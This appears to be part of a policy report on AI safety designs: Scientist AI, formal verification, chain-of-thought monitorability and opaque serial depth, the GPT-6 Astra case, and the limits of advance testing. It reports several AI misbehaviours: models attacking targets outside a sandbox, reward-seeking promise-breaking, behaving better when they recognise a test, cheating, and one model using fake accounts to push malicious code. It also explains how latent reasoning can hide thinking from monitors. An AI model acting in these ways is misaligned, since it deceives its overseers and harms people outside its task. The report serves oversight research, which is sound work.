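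Ordinary code, which outsiders can audit, decides what to do with the predictions. Before it releases an answer, it uses the same Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the answer goes out (p₁) and if it doesn't (p₀). It compares the two in log-odds:

increase in risk = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

The system withholds the answer if the increase reaches a threshold. A rise in the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 2 per cent counts as an increase of about 0.70, and a rise from one in a million to two in a million counts as 0.69. The rule therefore responds to proportional changes, so designers would probably want a stricter threshold for worse harms.

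Training starts from random weights, and it might still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. To limit this risk, Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into bands according to how well they score in training, and prove a bound that applies at every stage:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

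The proof is short, and the result depends almost entirely on whether C and R are small. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards harm, so it does not select for dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine a Predictor that guards a mental-health chatbot, and a slow campaign of manipulation that needs 100 wrong approvals for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that make all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

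They call this figure illustrative, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. The figure still offers little reassurance, because all of a network's answers come from the same weights, so a single bias, such as a tendency to underrate gradual emotional harm, could produce thousands of wrong approvals at once. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors coincide with common ones. They add that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice, and that experiments could refute a claim that R is small but could not certify it. The guardrail also checks answers one at a time, and the theorem does not rule out that many individually acceptable answers might together cause harm, so developers would have to check for this separately.

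As of late 2026, the evidence for Scientist AI is almost entirely theoretical. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* Bengio described two kinds of trial to 80,000 Hours. In one, LawZero would train small models of under ten billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models trained on the same data. In the other, it would retrain a large existing model with the new objective, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee. His team had already found that most open-weight models score lower on standard tests after a little retraining on any data, probably because their developers had prepared them for those tests. This makes it hard to measure whether honesty reduces capability.

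In one experiment on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed the internal numbers of ordinary language models, with 8 to 32 billion weights, while the models processed one sentence. The models could identify which sentence was affected, often with perfect accuracy. Some training methods cause similar disturbances, so a model might be able to tell when it is in training. This is a reason to worry about current designs, but it does not show whether the alternative works.

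LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety. Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it must reason in steps that the Predictor can check and because causal explanations work better in unfamiliar situations. He concedes that it might too often fail to answer because its confidence is too low. But companies mostly want systems that act, and how much capability such systems would lose under this approach is unknown. Bengio intends to build agents on top of the Predictor, but he and his colleagues leave the safety of those agents to future work. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the project, if it succeeds, will have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

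Wiblin, who conducted the interview, reports that critics also object that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because frontier AI advances so quickly and is so expensive to match. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists by April 2026, and Bengio thinks a full-scale model would cost billions. A slowdown would do more to address this objection than any theorem could, and an agreement that also funded the design would do even more.

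### Systems bounded by proof

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio co-authored, sets out a stricter programme. Developers would need a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in that world model, or at least bounds the probability that it doesn't.

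Nobody has to trust the AI that writes such a proof. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker, a small and thoroughly tested program, rejects every invalid proof and the model tries again. American and Chinese inspectors could each run their own checker on the same proof.

Formal verification has started to work at scale for ordinary software. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first repairing bugs. They are more modest in scope than the verification of the operating system kernel seL4, which took experts 20 person-years. One of Claude's proofs shows that certain test programs built from a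 library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Work like this could make it harder for an AI to break out of a testing environment, if the proofs cover the weakness it would use.

But a proof about software does not show that a learned model will behave well. The program that runs a language model mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and a proof can show that it does this arithmetic correctly and never corrupts the computer's memory. The behaviour that worries people comes from the weights, which the program treats as data, so the same verified program would run a deceptive model as correctly as an honest one.

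Researchers can prove some things about learned networks directly. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) did so for networks of 300 neurons that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. The inputs were a few numbers such as distance, angle and speed, so it was easy to define bad advice. Others have since handled larger networks, mostly for narrow questions such as whether a tiny change to an image can change its label. Leading language models are vastly larger, and an even harder problem may be that nobody has a formula for "does not deceive its user".

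Bengio told 80,000 Hours that this is why he chose a different route. A complete guarantee would need a formula that equals 1 when harm occurs and 0 when it doesn't, which he considers essentially impossible wherever people and society are involved. Scientist AI instead uses a plain-language description of harm and hedges when the description is ambiguous. It aims for a low probability of disaster rather than the certainty a proof would offer. Even for software, Kleppmann expects that once proofs are easy to produce, the difficulty will be specifying the right property to prove.

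The loss of capability therefore varies widely between tasks. Regulators could let an untrusted AI work on code or mathematical theorems and accept only results that come with a proof, which requires little beyond computing time. Nobody can write the specification for running a hospital or negotiating a contract, so a system confined to provable tasks could not do either.

### Is any of them good enough?

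Some people would reject every design that now runs at scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody can choose what a trained system ends up wanting. On this view, readable reasoning may reveal a bad goal but gives developers no reliable way to replace it. The record of the four families partly supports this view. The sparse networks are tiny, the Predictor has not yet been demonstrated publicly, and the proofs don't cover the behaviour that matters most. Only language models are both general and highly capable, and the one safety property they offer is weakening. This is evidence against trusting a superintelligence built on any current design, but it is weaker evidence against using current systems, with safeguards, to help build something better.

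Others think that language models are already a favourable design and that keeping them should be the priority. The models do much of their hardest reasoning in text, and they have learned human ideas of honesty and harm from human writing. Researchers have also spent years learning how they fail. Byrnes warns that their successor would be much harder to align, which is another reason to keep them. Bengio, however, sees the same training on human writing as a source of deception and self-preservation. Both views could be right, because a model can learn from people what harm is and also how to hide it. Which lesson affects its behaviour more probably depends a good deal on what developers reward afterwards.

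In the interview, Wiblin argued for concentrating on current models even if they are unsafe. In his example, patching their worst faults cuts the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, so a perfect design could remove only the remaining 10 percentage points. Bengio replied that the two efforts are compatible, and that developing an alternative would cost a fraction of what the companies already spend. He seems right about the cost. Wiblin's example also depends on patching being effective. If it only cut the risk to 40 per cent, a perfect design could remove four times as much risk as the patches did.

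If regulators had to choose today, they would have a good case for protecting readable reasoning in language models, since no other family of designs could do the expert-level work that a slowdown needs. They would also have a good case for funding trials of the other families, but little basis for ordering the industry to switch to one of them.

| Family | Property offered | Largest working example | Main doubt |
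|---|---|---|---|
| Language models that reason in text | Readable reasoning | Leading commercial models such as Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra | Important reasoning may move out of the text |
| Networks built to be interpretable | Understandable internals | Steerling-8B, with eight billion weights, for labelled concepts; much smaller sparse networks for whole circuits | Circuits may stop making sense at scale, and sparse networks cost at least 100 times as much to run |
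| Non-agentic predictors | No goals of their own | None demonstrated publicly; LawZero plans its first products in 2027 | The safety bound depends on quantities that nobody can measure, and agents built on the Predictor fall outside it |
| Systems bounded by proof | Proved limits on behaviour | Security proofs for 123 software libraries; nothing comparable for a large language model | Nobody can write harm to people as a formula |

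## Measuring how much a design can reason out of sight

Regulators who want to protect readable reasoning need to know which designs threaten it, preferably before a company has spent billions on one. Their concern is monitorability, or how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Testers can measure this directly only on a finished model. But it depends partly on how much thinking the architecture allows the network to do before it has to write something down, which an engineer can calculate from the plans. Engineers can't make a comparable calculation for the other safety properties, such as whether a network's circuits will make sense to people or whether the trained system will have goals of its own.

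### Why a standard transformer has to write

A transformer is a stack of layers. For each token of text, a list of numbers enters at the bottom, and every layer alters the numbers and passes them up. A mechanism called attention also lets each position draw on what lower layers have computed for earlier tokens. Through the layers themselves, information can therefore move up the stack or forward along the text, but never back down. The network chooses a token at the top, and that token enters at the bottom in the next round. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind explain in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that, in a standard transformer, feeding this token back in is the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

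Suppose a task is to scramble a number 200 times, each time starting from the previous result, and one layer can do one scrambling. A network of 80 layers can do 80 scramblings before it has to choose a token. To finish the task, it must write down its latest result and continue from there. A wider network would do no better, because it can't begin the 81st scrambling until it has the result of the 80th. Width helps only when parts of the work can be done at the same time. Adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but a network that adds them in pairs, then adds the sums in pairs, and so on, needs only ten rounds.

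How much a model has to write therefore depends on how much of the task must be done step by step. Under widely believed conjectures in complexity theory, some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time have no pairing shortcut. One is a standard form of planning, in which someone chooses a series of actions whose results are partly random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in a single pass. This helps overseers, since an AI that meant to deceive them for weeks would presumably have to plan. But a model doesn't need to write anything to work out what it can in one pass, so its chain of thought may reveal nothing about a simple misdeed.

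### Loops and feedback

A looped transformer runs some of the same layers more than once before it produces each token. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives several examples. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so it does 44 layers' worth of processing with the weights of 22. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192 layers' worth of processing.

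Looping saves memory rather than computation, because the second pass takes as much computation as another 22 layers would. Even so, *SMELT*, a September 2026 study that Raschka describes, estimated that looped models needed about 7 to 18 per cent less training than ordinary models to perform equally well when both used the same computation per token. The benefit varies by task. In one research model that lets its user choose the number of loops, scores on a common-sense test levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more, as one would expect if loops mainly give a model more room for step-by-step work.

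A looped model still chooses a token at the end of every pass and can still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between one token and the next.

Continuous latent reasoning goes further. In Coconut, a method from researchers at Meta, the model feeds the numbers from its last layer back into its first without choosing a token. It can repeat this for as many steps as the developer allows. The full-bandwidth transformer, an August 2026 design, writes a token at each step and feeds the internal numbers back alongside it. An overseer would see what looked like a normal chain of thought, while the model could carry a second line of reasoning in the numbers from the first step to the last.

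### Counting the hidden steps

A rough way to compare these designs is to count how many layers information can pass through between one readable token and the next. In an ordinary network of 80 layers, the count is 80. If the developer loops 40 of those layers four times and runs the other 40 once, the count is 40 + (4 × 40) = 200. If the developer instead feeds the internal numbers back for 100 steps, it is 80 × 100 = 8,000. Looping raises the count by a fixed amount, while each further step of feedback adds another 80 layers.

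Layers are a poor unit for anything official, though, because engineers don't agree on what counts as one. A developer could merge two layers into one on paper without changing what the network does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore break the network down into a circuit of very simple operations, most of which combine two numbers by adding them, multiplying them or taking the larger. The depth of a circuit is the longest chain of operations from an input to an output. They define the depth of a network as

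depth = the smallest value, over all circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

The opaque serial depth of a whole system is the largest such depth between one readable point and the next.

The worked example is a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer takes two operations in a row because it multiplies the input by a weight and then applies a simple function. The second takes four because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs, and applies the function. The output takes three because it multiplies and adds in the same way but doesn't apply the function. The network's depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

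The definition uses the smallest depth so that a clumsy implementation doesn't make a network seem deeper than it is. It also excludes enormous circuits, because a giant table listing the right answer to every possible input would make any system look shallow. In practice nobody can find the shallowest circuit for a large model, but any circuit that works gives an upper limit, which is what an overseer wants. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated limits from 4,490 for the smallest version they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 to the limit for the largest model. Their software produces estimates within seconds, and these are about 28 per cent higher than the figures they worked out by hand.

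They rely on human judgement to decide what counts as readable, which is a large question. They suggest testing whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the text, or asking what training rewarded the text for. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research turn the second suggestion into a rule. An output counts as readable only if the model first learned to produce ordinary human material in that output, such as prose or computer code, and still uses only tokens whose meanings come from that training or that people can understand individually. Developers also may not use the text to encode something else. Without that condition, a company could translate the model's internal numbers into English and back at every step, and call the result a chain of thought.

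For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives an approximate formula:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is how many internal numbers the network keeps for each token. With a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the expression in brackets equals 52 + 17 + 17 = 86. The three designs then compare as follows.

| Design | Count in layers | Approximate formal depth |
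|---|---|---|
| 80 layers, with a token after every pass | 80 | 6,880 |
| The same, with 40 of the layers looped four times | 200 | 17,200 |
| 80 layers, with internal numbers fed back for 100 steps | 8,000 | 688,000 |

Redwood found no open text-reasoning model with a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. The looped example would be slightly deeper than all of these models, and the latent one about 40 times as deep as the deepest. The gap for the latent example is wide enough to make the measure useful even if the formula is somewhat off. Looping is harder to judge. Two passes through 60 layers are no deeper than one pass through 120, so a modest loop may be harmless, but Redwood thinks even doubling the depth would equal years of normal growth.

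Engineers can calculate the official depth before training begins, because it doesn't depend on how developers train the model to behave. This is also a serious weakness, because a company could penalise long reasoning until the model wrote in an unintelligible shorthand, and the official depth would stay the same.

The measure also has some technical faults. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has a high depth because of long but tiny calculations, and Redwood attributes this to a flaw in its own definition of depth. Redwood does find the greater depth of another Chinese model, Kimi-K3, somewhat worrying. A bigger gap is that agents could pass each other parts of their internal memory, exchanging a great deal that nobody can read while adding little to the depth. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) therefore asks companies to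 describe such channels separately.

### The case of GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (2026) describes the immediate reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless". He pointed out that investigators had relied on the models' chains of thought to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

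Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". He said that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He agreed that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but said this was "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Kahn reported that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the reasoning legible. The company has not categorically confirmed the design.

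Several critics worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. They expected that once a leading company used loops, others would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow the reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, others might, and urged him to lead work on an industry standard with proper technical specifications. Pachocki's factor of two doesn't address this objection, because it describes OpenAI's present models and doesn't commit any company to a limit.

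OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". In the main tests, a second model, the monitor, read Astra's reasoning and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. The monitor did worse on Astra than on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that left out the evidence, and sometimes wrote none. Much of the difference disappeared when the testers compared chains of equal length, but it remained in two test settings. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, while monitors that saw both actions and reasoning generally did worse.

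OpenAI also tested how well the model could control the form of its reasoning when a user asked it to, for example by writing only in lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. In reasoning chains of roughly 1,000 tokens, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. When testers told Astra to hide misbehaviour, it could sometimes evade monitors on simple tasks, but it apparently could not conceal the reasoning that harder tasks required.

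The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured what Astra can do without writing any reasoning. Its measure is the length in minutes of the mathematics competition problems that a model solves half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.6 minutes and Astra scored 30.9. The institute warns that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its score, but the increase is more than eightfold, so Astra's score could be substantially inflated and its true score still be well above Sol's.

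#### Did the loops cause it?

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes the decline to the model's greater control over its written reasoning on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. In the system card, OpenAI adds that it is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the increase in control, which occurred during reinforcement learning. This denial covers only control over the text. OpenAI also found that such control rises together with the ability to solve problems without writing, which extra loops would be expected to improve.

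Raschka thinks it highly likely that Astra uses loops but doubts that they explain much. More capable models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they write less. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of GPT-5.6 Sol, needs about 80 per cent more tokens than Sol for similar performance, yet few people conclude from this that Sol is dangerously opaque. Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant contributor. Other companies' experience partly supports Pachocki. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and Google DeepMind has said that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, although it still finds the model's reasoning legible. Outsiders don't know enough about these models' architectures to rule them out as a cause.

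Pachocki's figure doesn't settle the matter, because depth could double either by running the whole network twice or by building an ordinary network with twice as many layers. Doubling the depth also doesn't have to double what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, since one extra stage may be enough to solve a whole class of problems. The cleanest evidence would come from training two models by the same recipe, one with loops and one without. Short of that, OpenAI could report the depth of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Redwood proposes that companies publish such figures for all their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes, and suggests that an outside evaluator could check them by interviewing staff, without seeing the architecture.

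#### Better behaviour, less visibility

Astra behaved much better than its predecessor on several of OpenAI's other tests. The launch post reports that, on computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour and without the usual extra safeguards, the rate of unwanted behaviour fell from 22.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4 per cent for Astra. In a related system card test set in simulated workplaces, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0 to 6.8 per cent.

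OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. This result deserves less weight because the monitor relied partly on the chain of thought. If Astra reveals less there, the monitor may have missed some of its misbehaviour. The computer-use tests are less affected by this problem because they record what the model did, but they have other problems, including that Astra often seems to notice when it is being tested.

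A model that behaves better than others can also still behave badly. The UK institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to be open by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

OpenAI decided that the improvement in behaviour justified releasing the model. It argues that alignment is the main protection and monitoring an additional one. This is reasonable but incomplete, because a company learns whether its alignment training has worked partly by reading the model's reasoning. Each decline in monitorability therefore weakens the evidence for the next claim of better alignment. OpenAI accepts this in general, and says it will not let monitoring degrade beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that good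 behaviour carries over to new situations, but it has not said what the limit is. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical reading of the system card, predicts that within a year chain-of-thought monitoring will very probably be unable to serve the purpose companies now use it for.

### Five things that have to go right

An architecture that forces a model to write out its reasoning is not enough to make monitoring work. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) sets out five conditions that must all hold, and proposes something that companies should disclose for each.

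| Condition | One way it can fail | Proposed disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| The chain of thought exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning | The model reasons in internal numbers | Access to the raw reasoning for qualified outsiders, with details of the architecture |
| People can read it | The text drifts into a private shorthand | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| It reflects the real computation | The model settles on an answer and then invents reasons | Results from several tests of faithfulness |
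| A monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak or accepts a plausible excuse | The share of harmful actions that escape it |
| Reading it adds something to watching actions | The text becomes too thin to help | Detection rates with and without the chain of thought |

Opaque serial depth is directly relevant only to the first row. The third is probably the hardest to test, because reasoning can be unfaithful in several ways. A tester can plant a hint and see whether the model reports using it, which catches invented reasons. To find out whether the model depends on the content of its written steps, the tester can change them and see whether the answer changes. To look for a hidden code, the tester can reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. If performance drops, the exact words carried information that a reader would miss.

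Davies and Bearman audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. All three fully reported how much the chain of thought adds to monitoring. On each of the other four items, all three got only partial marks, typically because they covered a single method or published a summary instead of the data. The companies also define legibility and faithfulness differently, so an outsider can't tell whose models are easier to monitor. Most of the results come from the companies' own private tests.

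The choice of the five disclosures is a matter of judgement. Davies and an earlier co-author scored 21 candidates from 1 to 5 on qualities such as informativeness, but defined only the two ends of the scale, as Davies and Bearman acknowledge. Each of the five is already reported in some form by at least one leading company, so companies would have little basis for calling the list impractical. It is less clear that disclosure would preserve anything. OpenAI released Astra despite heavy criticism of its figures, which Davies and Bearman think suggests that damage to a company's reputation may not be enough.

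### Can overseers do without the text?

If overseers could monitor hidden reasoning just as well by other means, opaque serial depth would matter much less. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov tested this in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (August 2026). They compared four versions of a small language model with about a billion weights. One wrote out its reasoning, two reasoned in internal numbers, and one answered directly. Each answered questions in mathematics and everyday knowledge, with and without a hint such as a user's remark about what the answer might be. If adding the hint changed a model's answer to the one it suggested, the researchers counted the model as relying on the hint. They also trained all the models further so that they would rely on hints at a range of rates.

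The monitors then had to detect this reliance from the hinted run alone. Some read the text, others read an attempted translation of the internal numbers into words, and a third group, called probes, looked for patterns in the numbers themselves.

Reading the written reasoning worked well in mathematics, because a model that had copied the hint often contradicted itself. Its last calculation disagreed with its final answer in 79 per cent of these cases, against 4 per cent of the others. The written reasoning gave no advantage on everyday questions, because a model can find a plausible argument for almost any answer. Probes on the final answer were the most consistent monitors across all the versions. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that, in their setup, how well a model could be monitored depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether it reasoned in text.

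Their result counts against the view that latent reasoning makes oversight impossible, but it should reassure a regulator less than the headline suggests. The researchers trained the probes on thousands of cases in which they already knew whether the model had relied on a hint, and nobody has a comparable collection of real scheming. A language model with no special training also did almost as well as a probe by reading only the written mathematics. On a new set of problems, the language model scored 0.87 and the probe scored 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

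The probes also generalised poorly to new subjects. On an unfamiliar set of everyday questions, the probe for the model that reasoned in text scored 0.76. The probes for the two latent models scored 0.74 and 0.53, the second of which was barely better than chance. Moreover, copying a hint takes very little reasoning, so the experiment is weak evidence about a much larger model with enough opaque serial depth to work through a long plan in its internal numbers.

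### Using a depth figure

A low depth assures an overseer that a model can't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing text. If a model has a depth of 6,880, any reasoning that needs more than 6,880 simple operations in a row has to pass through text at some point. Few other safety claims about large networks have this kind of mathematical backing. Governments could also use the figure to distinguish ordinary designs from heavily latent ones before anyone trains them, even if they never make it a legal limit.

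The assurance covers the length of the hidden reasoning but not how much a model achieves with it. Without writing out its reasoning, Astra can complete tasks that take people several times as long as any GPT-5.6 Sol could complete that way. If Pachocki is right, Astra does so with at most twice the depth of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better training evidently lets a model do more useful work in a similar number of steps, so a depth that looks safe today may allow much more capable hidden reasoning in three years. Testers would have to keep measuring what each finished model can do without writing out its reasoning.

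A model's depth also doesn't indicate its aims. A deep model may be honest, and a shallow one may have terrible aims but write them down in plain English, which gives the overseer a chance to stop it. In September 2026, a regulator who looked only at monitorability would have preferred GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it misbehaved about nine times as often as Astra on OpenAI's computer-use test. If the regulator had looked only at behaviour, they would have preferred Astra, but would have had a harder time finding out why it behaved so well.

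## Why a judgement made in advance can be wrong

Engineers can calculate a design's opaque serial depth from its plans. For almost everything else a regulator would want to know, somebody has to build a small version, test it and guess how a bigger one would behave. That guess can be wrong even if everyone involved is careful and honest, and some of them will have money at stake.

### Results that change with scale

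Before the transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM, which reads text in order and carries a running memory. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models of both kinds and measured how much more computation the LSTM needed to predict text equally well. It needed 7.9 times as much to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the amounts of computation that developers used in 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. A regulator who compared the two designs only at the easy target would have underestimated the transformer's advantage at that scale almost tenfold.

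Most improvements don't behave like this. The later refinements to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave about the same benefit at every size, and together they cut the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. By their extrapolation, 88 per cent of the progress they could account for, measured logarithmically, came from two changes whose benefit depends on scale: the transformer itself, and a correction to an influential 2020 rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more training data. The 2020 rule was derived by fitting a trend to models of several sizes and extending it, which is roughly what a regulator would do. The trend was wrong, partly because the models were too small.

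The figure of 77 is extrapolated from models with fewer than 30 million weights. The pattern may also not last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they kept getting more computation. If an agreement froze the supply of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well at small scale.

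Gundlach and colleagues measured efficiency, and nobody has done the same for alignability. But their result matters for channelling because the extra compute a safer design needs could grow with scale. If a favoured design compared with its rival as the LSTM did with the transformer, it would need eight times as much compute as the rival in the trial and 77 times as much at the scale companies use. Companies would then have a strong reason to drop it when the agreement ended.

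Alignability probably depends on scale too. A model that is too weak to plan a deception will pass every test for deception, and the circuits in sparse networks became harder to understand as the networks grew. Scale could also help in some ways, since a larger model may better understand what its developers meant. The obvious remedy is to test a design at several sizes and approve only a limited step beyond the largest size tested. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly. Regulators would therefore have to pay for some large trials.

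### The same architecture, trained differently

Even at a fixed size, an architecture doesn't determine how a model behaves. The best evidence comes from a single training run of OpenAI's o3. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies versions of the model that OpenAI saved early and late in the run, before any safety training. It tests whether the model was doing what its developers intended or what it believed its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. These usually look identical because graders mostly reward the intended behaviour.

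To separate them, the researchers made two copies of each version and trained the copies on invented articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a task that it could not finish without a restricted tool, and required it to promise a supervisor not to use the tool.

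| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

An inspector who saw only the copies that believed honesty was rewarded would have concluded that training had made the model more honest, since broken promises fell from 24 to 9 per cent. Results from the other copies suggest that the late version was honest mainly when it expected a reward.

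It is unclear how general this effect is. In December 2026 the blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Olmo 3 is weaker than o3 and was trained differently, so both results could be right. But if the effect appears only in stronger models or after longer training, a regulator who ran trials on small open models would have missed it.

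Researchers are only starting to work out which kinds of training spread which traits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A simpler toy model, *Physics of RL*, supports the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. This is intuitive because working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, unlike a trick that suits only one.

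Regulators who stop a trial too early may see only a minor fault that would grow with further training. Suppose a model starts with a 1 per cent chance of reasoning about its grader, and each round of training multiplies the odds by 1.05. The chance is about 10 per cent after 50 rounds and 57 per cent after 100.

A judgement may also be wrong because of chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026), a small model chose its own rewards in 60 training runs. All the runs started from the same model, and those within each of two versions of the set-up used the same prompts in the same order, yet every resulting model was somewhat different. This was a toy project with a very odd training signal, and ordinary training presumably varies less, but the result is still a reason not to judge a design by one run.

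Regulators would therefore have to approve a whole training recipe, not just an architecture. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the o3 experiment, recommends looking for reward-seeking in versions saved during training as well as in the finished model. This is practical for a regulator too, if the developer keeps those versions and hands them over.

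### Models that recognise a test

A model that behaves well because it expects a reward can behave well when it notices that it is being tested and badly when it doesn't. Models now often notice tests. In 96 per cent of episodes in one pre-release test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. The institute's own summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), concludes that several properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening.

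If a model wonders whether it is being tested but behaves as it would have anyway, no harm is done. The size of the change in behaviour matters most to regulators, and there is much less evidence about that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, but gave little indication of how differently the model would otherwise have behaved.

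In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat, with and without an opening line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of attempts without the line and 53 per cent with it. The older model therefore cheated less than twice as often as the newer one without the line, but almost eight times as often with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task, but a regulator who compared designs only in announced tests could overestimate an improvement by a similar amount.

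Experts also disagree about how to explain real cases. During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better when investigators looked into the incident. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test.

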